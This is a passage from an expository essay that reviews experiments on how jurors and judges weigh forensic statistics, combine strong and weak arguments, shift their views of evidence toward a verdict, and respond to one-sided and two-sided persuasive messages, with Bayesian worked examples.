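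The wording also mattered. Students gave an average of 72% when they read that an innocent suspect had only a 2% chance of matching, and 53% when they read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

About 13% of the students answered exactly 98%, apparently by subtracting 2 from 100. Thompson and Schumann call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that someone who matches is innocent. If every lawyer owns a briefcase and so does one person in ten overall, it does not follow that a briefcase owner is 90% likely to be a lawyer. Another 12.5% of the students did not change their estimate at all. They may have committed the defence attorney's fallacy, which is to dismiss a match because thousands of other people would match too, even though most of those people were nowhere near the shop.

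In a second experiment, 73 students advised a detective who thought there was a 10% chance that a suspect was the killer. The detective then learned that the suspect had the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 92%, but the students recommended 28% on average. They had also read a prosecution argument and a defence argument, each based on a fallacy. More than two-thirds accepted the defence's argument, and 29% accepted the prosecution's.

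### Reasons to hold back

The calculation for the hair assumes that nobody planted it and that the examiner made no mistake. Tribe's objection to the palm print applies here too, but in defence of the students. The table shows how the correct answer changes with the chance that an innocent suspect would appear to match for a reason other than coincidence.

| Chance of a false match from error or planting | Correct probability of guilt after the match |
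|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 61% |

A student who thought the hair examiner had about an 18% chance of being wrong would have been right to answer 63%. Nobody had told the students how often hair examiners make mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether they misjudged the statistic or distrusted the examiner.

In *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, Schklar and Diamond (1999) looked for this kind of distrust. They gave 219 psychology students a two-page account of a sexual assault trial in which an expert testified to a DNA match. Depending on the version, the expert gave the chance of a coincidental match, the chance of a laboratory error, or both. The students' beliefs about laboratory errors and deliberate tampering affected how much weight they gave the match. They therefore considered the kind of possibility that Tribe expected jurors to overlook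 when given a number.

Even so, they gave the DNA evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires, and they made mistakes combining the chance of a coincidental match with the chance of a laboratory error. If the first is one in a billion and the second is 2 in 100, the chance of a false match is almost exactly 2 in 100.

### Explaining the number

Faigman and Baglioni (1988), in *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process*, tested Finkelstein and Fairley's remedy and found that it did little good. They gave 180 adult students a trial transcript in which an expert presented blood-group statistics and explained their significance with Bayes' rule. Most of the students virtually ignored both the statistics and the explanation. The exceptions were those who read about group AB, the rarest, and those who had explicitly stated a starting probability.

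In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris (2005) had more success reducing this problem among members of an Illinois jury pool, who also undervalued the DNA match. Some ways of presenting the match statistic helped without leading them into fallacies that exaggerate a match. Mentioning laboratory errors, when it had any effect, made jurors more willing to convict, although Nance and Morris had expected it to make them more cautious.

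That can be rational, depending on the error rate a juror had already assumed. The chance of a coincidental match in the study was 1 in 40,000, and some participants heard that laboratories wrongly report a match once in 1,000 comparisons. Anyone who had assumed that laboratories never err should have cut the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to a little under 1,000. But a juror who had feared one error in 50 should have trusted the match more after hearing the figure.

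*Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reports a more realistic mock trial. In it, 480 people called for jury service in Delaware watched a 70-minute video about a bank robbery, then deliberated in groups of eight. Two hairs in the robber's discarded sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, a type of DNA that everyone in the same maternal line shares. The prosecution's expert said the test would exclude 99.98% of white men, which left about six in the area who could have been the source. The defence's expert put the number at 57.

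In a study by Kaye and colleagues, 40% of jurors agreed after deliberating that the DNA evidence was worthless because other people could have left the hairs. Even on the defence's figures, the match narrowed the possible sources from nearly 29,000 white men to 57, which multiplies the odds that the defendant left the hairs by about 500. The researchers estimate very roughly that 16% of jurors committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

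The questionnaire may overstate how many jurors dismissed the match. In deliberation, few argued that the match was irrelevant, and more said that it left a reasonable doubt. One juror correctly combined the DNA with a description, observing that the 57 would not all be "six foot tall, 170 pounds with a scar on their face". Others could not check the statistic but sensibly asked whether the FBI's sample of about 5,000 people represented the town.

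### When jurors overvalue a match

Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013), in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, dispute the usual conclusion that jurors undervalue forensic evidence. They point out that earlier experiments asked for a probability from 0 to 100%. If the right answer is 99.9%, someone who overvalues the evidence has almost no room to show it, while someone who undervalues it can answer far below that. Averaging their answers will suggest that people undervalue the evidence.

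Thompson and colleagues tested how students and members of a county jury pool weigh DNA evidence. On average, participants' judgments were close to what Bayes' rule requires, and they responded appropriately when the chance of a falsely reported match changed. But they gave the match too much weight when this chance was high compared with the chance of a coincidental match.

Tribe's prediction fits this situation best. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of a defendant's guilt at 1 in 1,000, and an expert says that only one person in a trillion would share the DNA profile. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 100 comparisons, the match raises the probability of guilt to only about 9%. A juror who considers the one-in-a-trillion figure but overlooks the laboratory's error rate will be almost certain of guilt.

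The type of evidence matters as well as the statistic the expert gives. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) asked 541 US adults to judge a sexual assault case with either a DNA match or a matching shoeprint. The expert described the two in equally strong terms, for example saying that one person in 100, or one pair of shoes in 100, would match. Of the participants given the DNA match, 24.1% voted to convict, compared with 9.9% of those given the shoeprint.

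Thompson and Newman also asked participants to estimate the chances of a coincidence, a laboratory error and a frame-up. They then used a Bayesian model to calculate how much weight the evidence deserved given each person's own estimates. Participants gave the DNA evidence about the right weight by this standard, but gave the shoeprint too little.

Such estimates limit how much more a rarer match should count. If error and frame-ups together have a one-in-1,000 chance of incriminating an innocent person, a match that one person in a million would share is only about 11 times as strong as a match that one in 100 would share, although it is 10,000 times as rare. Participants who responded weakly to the rarer match may have had a good reason.

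Putting evidence into numbers can even reduce its influence. According to Engel's (2022) survey of experiments, *Judicial Decision-Making*, experts' qualitative statements carry more weight than quantitative ones, and admitting a method's limits makes no measurable difference.

### The blue bus

Suppose a bus causes an accident at night and nobody can say which company owned it, but the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses on that road. Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence, because it describes a class of cases rather than this one in particular. Thompson and Schumann note that courts almost always reject such evidence, though most courts admit statistics on how common a matching characteristic is.

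In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells published experiments on cases of this kind. Some people learned only the company's share of the traffic, while others learned that a witness who was right 80% of the time had identified one of the company's buses. Both groups thought there was about an 80% chance that the company's bus was responsible, but the second group was much more willing to hold the company liable. Psychologists call this the Wells effect.

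Wells explained this by saying that people want evidence that depends on what happened. If the bus turns out to have been grey, the witness was wrong, but Blue still owns 80% of the buses. Tribe had noticed the same property. The company's share of the traffic is the same whichever bus was involved, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can only set a juror's starting odds. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, which also gives an 80% probability that the bus was Blue's if the juror starts from even odds.

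A judge who cares only about being right as often as possible should treat the two cases alike. Tribe gave two reasons to treat them differently. First, a plaintiff who brings only traffic statistics may have looked for better evidence and found that it pointed to someone else, which would lower the probability below 80%. This can't explain Wells's result, because people's own estimates stayed at about 80%. Second, if statistics were enough to win, Blue would have to pay for every unexplained accident on the road, however careful its drivers were, while its rival would pay for none.

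The Wells effect is evidence against jurors favouring either kind of hard evidence. Both versions of the case contain the same number, and jurors find the traffic share less persuasive than the witness even though it is easier to check. A juror could count the buses in a timetable but could never confirm what the witness saw. An adjudicator might similarly reject the statistic that tenants cause 80% of worktop burns as a reason to charge a tenant, but accept the word of a neighbour who says they saw the hot pan.

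### Receipts, relatives and strangers

Alibis offer a better test of how people treat evidence they can check. In 2004 Elizabeth Olson and Gary Wells proposed ranking alibis by their physical evidence and witnesses. Physical evidence ranks higher if it is hard to fake, so a dated security video ranks above a cash receipt, which the suspect could have picked up anywhere. A stranger ranks above a friend or relative, who might lie for the suspect. In their experiment, people were more likely to believe an alibi backed by physical evidence.

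A small survey in *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* (Sauerland, Krix and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference for physical evidence of guilt. Twenty-two people rated the reliability of different types of evidence from 0 to 10. On average, they gave DNA 8.2, camera footage 7.9, and an identification in which the witness sees only one suspect 3.8.

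These results do not show that people overvalue physical evidence, because the researchers did not calculate how much weight it deserved. A video that is hard to fake should count for more than a brother's word, because the brother would probably support the suspect whether or not the alibi was true. The likelihood ratio of his testimony is therefore close to 1.

Most suspects have only people to vouch for them. Price, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Children as Alibi Corroborators for Adults* that witnesses support most alibis, and that people are less likely to believe a witness who is close to the suspect. Most people who were convicted and later cleared had offered an alibi that nobody believed. This doesn't show how often true alibis fail, because people whose alibis are believed are seldom convicted. But innocent people often spend the evening with their families, and a judge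 who insists on physical proof favours suspects who happened to be caught on camera.

Testimony from a witness with no reason to lie may still be weak evidence. Price and colleagues had two adults lead science activities for children aged six to eight, and for about half the children, one of the adults left the room for ten minutes. When questioned within a day, 77% of the children whose leader had left did not report it. Among those whose leader had stayed, 93% correctly reported no departure. A child is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to report no departure when the leader stayed as when she left. In a second study, with older children and a more noticeable departure, 32% failed to report it three days later.

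Physical evidence can also change what witnesses say. In Sauerland and colleagues' main experiment, each participant worked across a partition from another person, who was secretly helping the researchers, while someone apparently stole the experimenter's phone from another room. All 109 participants in the analysis first confirmed that the other person had stayed in the room. Several days later, some heard that a witness had identified the other person from a photograph or that a camera had filmed them entering the room with the phone. Only 47% of these participants confirmed the alibi in writing, compared with 81% of those who heard of no such evidence.

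Both pieces of evidence were invented. Participants had some reason to reconsider, since the partition had blocked their view of the door. But a jury that sees the footage and hears that the alibi witness has backed down may count two points against the defendant when there is only one. In this case the harder evidence does displace the softer, but it does so before the jurors begin to weigh either.

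### Experts and insinuations

Jurors who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still consider the expert's credentials. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested this in 1996 with a mock trial about whether exposure to a chemical had caused a worker's illness. The expert had either strong or modest credentials and spoke in either simple or complicated language. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the language was complicated.

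Relying on credentials is reasonable if better-qualified experts are more often right. It also means that a well-qualified expert may be just as persuasive when jurors find the testimony hard to understand.

Recent experiments suggest that an expert's credentials matter less than whether jurors find the explanation satisfying. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three mock-jury studies in which 1,853 people read an expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. The studies varied whether the expert had a doctorate or a bachelor's degree, had handled the evidence personally, and was a man or a woman. None of these consistently affected verdicts. Jurors who found the explanation satisfying thought the expert more knowledgeable and were more likely to reach the verdict the testimony supported.

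Some of those jurors may have liked the explanation because they already believed the defendant was guilty. Being satisfied by a claim is also different from checking it, since, as Gittings and colleagues point out, people know whether an explanation satisfies them even when they can't tell whether it is correct.

Jurors can also give weight to a claim made without any evidence. In 1990 Kassin, Williams and Saunders had people read a rape trial in which a lawyer cross-examining a witness asked a question that implied, without proof, something damaging about the witness's reputation. When the witness was an expert, the question lowered the expert's credibility even if the expert denied the suggestion or the judge upheld an objection to it. Such a question did not harm the credibility of the alleged victim. Professional judges may do little better than jurors, since Engel reports that they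 too have trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence.

Tribe was therefore mostly wrong about how jurors treat numbers. With common hair types, blood groups and shoeprints, they tend to give the statistic too little weight, and they keep considering frame-ups, careless laboratories and unrepresentative samples. The danger Tribe described is greatest with DNA, when the chance of a coincidental match is tiny and the chance of a laboratory error is much larger. None of these experiments tested whether statistical evidence about identity distracts jurors from a defendant's intentions. They also could not test Tribe's moral objection that asking jurors to put a figure on guilt before the defence has finished undermines the presumption of innocence.

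## How are strong and weak arguments combined into one verdict?

A juror who gives each item of evidence the right weight can still combine them wrongly. Most of the experiments on Tribe's prediction changed one item and measured its effect, but a verdict usually depends on several items, some strong and some weak. A weak argument can reduce the effect of a strong one, or even persuade a judge of the opposite conclusion. Judges also revise their opinion of each item as they move towards a verdict, until most of the items seem to support it.

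### Adding and averaging

Suppose the adjudicator in the deposit dispute rates each argument from 0 (no support) to 100 (conclusive), and gives the landlord's photographs 80. The landlord then adds that the tenant was always frying something. The adjudicator can't check this and rates it 40, as weak support for the landlord.

The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people combine such ratings by simple algebra, which Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, describe as typically a weighted average. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the ratings of two arguments and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights, the formula is:

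- Overall judgment = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

With equal weights, the landlord's case falls from 80 to 60. If the frying claim has only a quarter of the photographs' weight, the case falls to 72. A smaller weight makes the drop smaller, but a claim rated below the current average can never raise that average.

Under Bayes' rule, the same claim helps. Suppose the photographs have a likelihood ratio of 4 and the frying claim has an independent ratio of 1.5. From even odds, the photographs alone raise the probability that the tenant caused the burn to 0.80. With the frying claim, the combined ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the probability rises to 0.86. Psychologists call this adding because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. Even a weak claim raises the total if its ratio is above 1.

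Averaging is a sensible way to combine estimates of the same amount. If one surveyor says the repair will cost £80 and another says £40, £60 is a reasonable guess. But two reasons to think that the tenant burnt the worktop are not estimates of one amount, so averaging does not suit them.

### Diluting a strong argument

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported that irrelevant facts about a person weakened the predictions people made from relevant ones. They called this the dilution effect. In *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (2013), Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues also use the term for weak supporting evidence.

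In a 1975 demonstration by Shanteau, an experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, replacing each bead after drawing it. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and Box B was the reverse. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from Box A.

| Beads drawn so far | Average estimate for Box A | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two white | 69.3% | 84% |
| Three white, one red | 64.0% | 84% |
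| Four white, two red | 60.6% | 84% |

Each later pair contains one white bead and one red, which cancel out, so the correct answer stays the same. But participants treated the mixed pairs as a reason to be less sure, as they would if they were averaging.

Hotaling and colleagues found dilution with faces too. They asked 19 students to decide which of two families a face belonged to, and separately varied how strongly the top and bottom halves resembled each family. Students were less accurate when a strong half came with a weak half from the same family than when they saw the strong half alone. The effect was larger when the researchers moved the halves apart, which made it harder to see them as one face.

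But two weak halves were better than one. Simple averaging can't explain this, since the average of two equal items is the same as either. A version of Anderson's formula that includes a neutral starting opinion would predict some improvement, because the second half further reduces the influence of that opinion.

Dilution may have causes other than averaging. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people usually mention things because they matter. A judge who hears that the tenant keeps a cat may assume somebody thought it was relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the irrelevant facts in the 1981 study made the person seem a less typical member of the category the prediction relied on. Facts that make the person seem more typical can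 strengthen the prediction instead.

The mistake may also come before the weak evidence arrives. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect in five experiments, but finds that it didn't come from people combining the evidence badly. The earlier paper *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports that people judged the combined evidence accurately and overrated the strong item when they saw it alone. On this account, adding the weak item corrects an exaggerated opinion. This account can't explain the bead experiment, where the first estimate was already too low and the later ones were worse.

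These findings suggest that an advocate with one strong, checkable argument may do better to present it alone. An honest advocate who mentions every relevant fact could lose to one who mentions only the best fact.

### A weak case that backfires

Dilution reduces the effect of strong evidence. In the weak evidence effect, a weak argument for a conclusion leaves people believing that conclusion less than if they had heard no argument at all.

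Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman named the effect in 2011. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) illustrates their method with the question of whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, where the weak evidence was a Colorado newspaper's endorsement of one Republican candidate. In their first experiment, according to the abstract reproduced in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, people who received weak positive evidence thought public policies were less likely to succeed than people who received none, even though others had judged the same evidence to be supportive. One explanation is that people think about the weak cause they are given and forget the other ways the outcome could happen.

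In four experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), people heard two sides of a dispute. A case that they judged to be weak support for one side often raised their confidence in the other. This was more likely when the weak case followed a strong one for the opposing side.

McKenzie and colleagues explain this with a reference point. People expect each side to present a biased selection of the evidence, so they compare its case with a demanding standard. A case that falls short counts against the side presenting it. In the form that later researchers tested, the rule is:

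- New belief = old belief + *η* × (strength of the case − *R*)

*R* is the reference point, and *η* is how much each unit of strength changes belief. Suppose a judge starts at 50%, expects a case of strength 6 (*R* = 6) and changes belief by 5 percentage points per unit (*η* = 5). A case of strength 4 then lowers belief to 40%, even though it contains only favourable evidence. If *R* were 0, the same case would raise belief to 70%.

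The standard people apply to a weak case can change when the case is clearly unbiased. People then shifted their judgment toward the side it supported. A vague letter from a neighbour may therefore help a tenant if it is in a neutral inspector's file, but harm the tenant if it is all their solicitor can offer.

### The Stick Contest

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) offers a rival explanation that doesn't need a separate reference point. If advocates show their best evidence, a weak item implies that they have nothing better. This resembles the inference from an advocate's silence.

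Their model has two parts. In the formulas below, *w* is a possible state of the world, *u* is the evidence shown, *g* is the conclusion the speaker wants, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

- The judge: *P*(*w* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *w*) × *P*(*w*)
- The speaker: *S*(*u* | *w*) ∝ (*L*(*w* | *u*) × *L*(*g* | *u*)ᵝ)ᵅ

The first line is Bayes' rule. The judge's new belief in a state depends on the old belief, *P*(*w*), and on the chance that the speaker would show this evidence in that state, *S*(*u* | *w*). The second line describes how the speaker chooses evidence. *L* is the belief of a naive listener who takes evidence at face value. The speaker prefers evidence that would lead this listener to the truth (*w*) and to the speaker's desired conclusion (*g*). A larger *β* means a more biased speaker, and a larger *α* means one who chooses the preferred evidence more consistently.

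Suppose a speaker has two equally informative items, one that would bring a naive listener to 80% belief in the desired conclusion and one that would bring them to 40%. With *α* at 1, the speaker is equally likely to show either item if *β* is 0, but shows the stronger one four times as often if *β* is 2, since 0.8² is four times 0.4². In the second case, a judge who sees the weaker item should suspect that the stronger one doesn't exist.

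Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which two contestants, but not the judge, can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wants the judge to decide that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wants the opposite. Each shows the judge one of the five sticks. The 723 participants first predicted which stick a contestant would show from a sample set, and then judged a new set after seeing one stick.

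The weakest evidence for "longer" was a 6-inch stick. The table shows how much the right response depends on how the contestant chose, assuming each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. Before anyone shows a stick, the chance that the average is above 5 is 47%, which is less than half because the average is sometimes exactly 5.

| Stick shown | Chance of "longer" if picked at random | Chance of "longer" if it is the longest |
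|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

Two-thirds of participants (67%) expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so the weak stick didn't turn them against the contestant. The first group's belief fell, as it should have, but much less than the table shows for someone certain they were seeing the best stick, perhaps because they thought this was only likely.

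The experiment doesn't prove that expectations caused the difference, because Barnett and colleagues didn't assign expectations at random. People who expected the strongest stick may have been more attentive or motivated. All participants also had to think about the contestants' choices before judging, which may have made participants more suspicious than usual.

The statistical comparison between Barnett and colleagues' model and the reference-point model was close. On a measure where lower is better, the best version of Barnett and colleagues' model scored −16.4 and the reference-point model scored −13.3, each with a standard error above 9. The link between what people expected and how they judged is stronger evidence for Barnett and colleagues' model, because the reference-point model does not predict that link by itself. Barnett and colleagues accept that it could if the reference point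 depended on the source.

Both explanations fit McKenzie and colleagues' finding that a weak case stops backfiring when it is clearly unbiased. Neither easily explains why a newspaper endorsement would backfire when no advocate chose to present it. People may have imagined an advocate, or the effect may have more than one cause.

Barnett and colleagues' reasoning also doesn't justify dilution. If a landlord's only argument is that the tenant fried a lot, a judge should be suspicious, because it suggests the landlord has no good evidence. But when the landlord has already produced dated photographs, adding the claim about frying shouldn't make the judge think less of the photographs. The Stick Contest can't show whether people make this distinction, because each contestant showed only one stick.

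### Making a story

Averaging and adding both treat a case as a list of items. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed instead that jurors turn the evidence into a story. According to the summary in *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015), jurors in this model construct competing accounts of what happened, learn which verdicts are available, and choose the story that explains the most.

In one of Pennington and Hastie's experiments, about 70% of jurors convicted when they heard the testimony in the order of the story, and about 30% when they heard the same testimony in another order. If jurors simply gave each piece of testimony a fixed value and added or averaged the values, the order would have made no difference.

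Some jurors consider several stories and test each against the evidence. Others, according to *How Well Do Jurors Reason?*, select evidence to build a single story and don't acknowledge anything that conflicts with it. The second group tend to choose more extreme verdicts and feel very certain of them.

A story can give an uncheckable claim more influence than it deserves. The landlord's photographs show a clean worktop and then a burnt one, but nothing in between. The tenant's reported admission to putting down a hot pan fills that gap. An adjudicator may accept the admission because it completes the story, although a landlord inventing an admission would make it fit too. The model gives reason to expect this risk, but the experiment on the order of testimony doesn't test it.

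### Revising the evidence to fit the verdict

In experiments described in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak (2002) measured what happens to people's opinions of individual arguments as they decide a case. In the case they used, a software company called Quest sued an investor for libel after he posted a negative message online. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message caused the company's collapse and whether the internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

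Before reading about the dispute between Quest and an investor, students rated six points in an unrelated setting. Their ratings of different points were only weakly correlated. The students then split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for the investor, but 75% were highly confident in their verdict. Their ratings of all six points had moved towards the side they chose. Simon and Holyoak call these changes coherence shifts.

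Most of the shift came before students gave a final verdict, and it appeared even among students who had only been trying to memorize the case, so it was not just a way to justify a decision already made. Simon and Holyoak explain it with a network in which arguments for the same side strengthen each other and weaken opposing arguments, while the arguments and the verdict also influence each other.

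Some of this is reasonable, since genuine photographs of the damage make the reported admission more likely. The mistake is to count the photographs twice. Suppose the admission has an independent ratio of 1.5, the same as the frying claim. The correct probability is then again 86%. If the adjudicator, already leaning towards the landlord, gives the admission a ratio of 4, the same as the photographs, the probability rises to 94% without any new evidence.

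Shifts can also spread to points that have no logical connection to the original one. In another version of the Quest case, some students read that the investor had a history of constructive criticism, and others read that he had a history of libelling companies. This affected their view of his motives, which was reasonable, but it also affected whether they thought the internet resembled a newspaper. That opinion then carried over to a separate dispute about employees' bonuses.

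Similar shifts appear outside libel cases. Read and colleagues asked 334 people to decide a murder case. Those who convicted came to see the evidence as more incriminating, and those who acquitted as less. Their general beliefs also changed, such as whether people can accurately identify someone they have seen once or twice. *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks* (Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler, 2008) found that people choosing a holiday destination changed their opinion of how reliable well-known weather forecasts were, in ways that supported their choice. In the experiments in *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015), changing people's emotions towards someone in a case also changed how they interpreted the facts.

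In Carbone's study, 306 mock jurors each read three incriminating and three exonerating pieces of evidence. Carbone randomized whether each piece, such as the fingerprints, pointed to guilt or innocence, to try to rule out the possibility that jurors were simply drawn to particular kinds of evidence. Jurors then said which way they leaned and read two ambiguous pieces of evidence, the defendant's phone records and a questionable alibi. They rated all the evidence from −7 (strongly implies innocence) to 7 (strongly implies guilt).

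| Average rating | Before reading the case | After a first leaning | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items, jurors who convicted | 0.47 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Ambiguous items, jurors who convicted | 1.00 | 2.20 | 2.51 |
| Clear items, jurors who acquitted | −0.76 | −1.51 | −1.46 |
| Ambiguous items, jurors who acquitted | −0.55 | −0.84 | −1.00 |

(The table leaves out 46 jurors who changed sides between their first leaning and their verdict.)

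Jurors didn't realize how much their ratings had changed. Those who convicted remembered their original ratings of the clear items as averaging 1.66, when the true average was 0.47. A judge explaining a verdict may therefore sincerely describe the evidence as much stronger than it first seemed to them.

Asking jurors to list flaws in each item as they read it didn't reduce the shifts. Carbone reports that in Simon's earlier work, asking people to consider that the other side might be right cut the shifts by about half. Perhaps people can find faults in individual items without questioning the story that connects them. Carbone found no shifts among public defenders, so the effect may depend on experience or on the task.

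### Do uncheckable claims bend more easily?

If judges revise their view of the evidence to fit a verdict, they may do so most easily with claims they can't check. An adjudicator who favours the tenant can dismiss the reported admission as a lie, but will find it harder to dismiss the burn shown in a photograph. No study appears to have tested this by changing only whether the judge could check a claim.

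In the nearest test, *The 'elasticity' of criminal evidence*, Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) gave police trainees a homicide case and then one more piece of evidence, which either supported or contradicted their suspicion of a suspect. Trainees thought the evidence was less reliable when it contradicted their suspicion, although its objective features were the same. The difference was larger for witness testimony than for DNA or a photograph. Ask and colleagues call evidence "elastic" if people can justify a wide range of opinions about it.

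*Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence* (Ask, Reinhard and colleagues, 2011) reports two later experiments with law students. The results only partly supported the researchers' explanation that people doubt elastic evidence to relieve the discomfort of being contradicted. Witness testimony and DNA also differ in more than elasticity, since DNA has a reputation for accuracy even though jurors can't check it themselves.

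Carbone's results don't suggest that ambiguity alone makes jurors' ratings of evidence easier to shift. Among jurors who convicted, ratings of the ambiguous items rose by 1.51 points and those of the clear items by 1.38. Among jurors who acquitted, ratings of the ambiguous items changed less than those of the clear ones. But ambiguous evidence is not the same as unverifiable evidence, since a phone record may be easy to confirm and still be open to interpretation.

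Checking a claim can limit this kind of revision only for the part of the claim that the check settles. An adjudicator who already favours the landlord can read the word "marked" in the inventory and still decide that it refers to knife scratches.

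## Does answering the other side's arguments make a case more convincing?

The landlord in the deposit dispute knows that the adjudicator will read the word "marked" in the inventory. A message that presents the photographs and ignores the inventory is one-sided, while one that also mentions the inventory is two-sided. A two-sided message is nonrefutational if the landlord only grants that the entry exists, and refutational if the landlord answers it, for example by pointing out that the earlier photograph shows no burn. On average, answering an opposing argument is slightly more persuasive than ignoring it, and mentioning it without an answer is slightly less persuasive, but the results vary a great deal from one message to the next.

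### From soldiers to meta-analyses

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield studied how the US Army's films and broadcasts affected soldiers' opinions. In one experiment, soldiers heard a talk arguing that Japan would take a long time to defeat. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and the other included some against it. According to a June 1949 summary by the Social Science Research Council, the two-sided version worked better on soldiers who had initially disagreed, and on the more intellectually able whatever their initial opinion. It worked worst on less able soldiers who already agreed, and may have weakened their opinion slightly.

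Later experiments gave little support to the council's conclusion that the best choice depends on the audience. In a 1999 meta-analysis of 107 studies, O'Keefe found that people's initial opinions and education made no substantial difference. He found that it did matter whether the message refuted the opposing arguments it mentioned and whether it was an advertisement.

| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
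|---|---|---|
| Refutational, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Nonrefutational, not advertising | No significant difference | Lower |
| Refutational advertising (few studies) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Nonrefutational advertising | Higher | No significant difference |

*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports average correlations with persuasion, with advertising studies included. For refutational messages, which answer opposing arguments, the correlation was 0.08 across 42 studies, equivalent to 54% agreement with such a message and 46% without one. The correlation for naming sources was about the same. For nonrefutational messages, which mention opposing arguments without answering them, it was −0.05 across the other 65 studies, equivalent to about 47.5% agreement with such a message and 52.5% without one.

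Other researchers found the same order. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) used 17 messages to test an earlier meta-analysis by Sally Jackson and Mike Allen. Refutational messages persuaded most, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis reached the same conclusion.

Hovland and colleagues asked a narrower question than the one a judge faces. According to *The Communication*, a textbook chapter on this research, they wanted to know how best to present a case when the weight of the evidence supports it. A judge who hears a good refutation, however, doesn't know whether the evidence supports the speaker's case.

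### How much an advocate can count on it

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a persuasive message, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of about 0.10. If persuasiveness were scored like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a choice with that effect would change the average score by about three points. The messages may still have been persuasive, because two versions can both work well and differ very little.

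On average, two-sided messages were about as persuasive as one-sided ones (the mean correlation was −0.002). This average pools messages that refute the opposing arguments with messages that only mention them, and the effects of the two types cancel out. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27. At the top of that range, about 64% of people would agree with the two-sided version and 36% with the one-sided version. At the bottom, the percentages would be reversed.

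Pooling the two types of message probably widens the interval. But O'Keefe and Hoeken also divided studies by one feature of the message or audience, across all the choices with enough data, and 90 of the 93 resulting intervals still included effects in both directions. Allen and colleagues found consistent effects across their 17 messages, though one team's messages are probably more alike than those of 107 separate studies.

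Of the 30 choices, only two, a sales technique and giving more evidence, had intervals entirely above zero. Giving more evidence had an average correlation of 0.225, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.40. A landlord with five minutes left may therefore do better by producing another document than by rebutting the tenant, although these studies didn't compare the two directly.

### Admissions that cost something

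A two-sided message may be more convincing because people trust speakers who say things against their own interest. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, describes a 1978 experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken. Participants learned about a speaker's background and audience before reading the speech. They found the speaker more sincere and more persuasive when the speech went against the bias this information had led them to expect.

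A Bayesian judge could reason similarly. Suppose honest advocates volunteer a weakness in their case 60% of the time and dishonest ones 20%. If the judge initially thinks an advocate is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, an admission raises the probability of honesty to 75%. But if dishonest advocates learn that this works and volunteer weaknesses just as often, an admission leaves the probability at 50%.

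Kotowski retells the psychologist Robert Cialdini's story of a waiter who exploited this trust. The waiter would warn customers that the dish they had ordered wasn't good that night and suggest a slightly cheaper one. The customers took this as proof that the waiter was on their side, so they ordered more and left bigger tips. The waiter gave up a little money on one dish and made more on the whole meal. An admission is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest person would lose more than they gained by making it.

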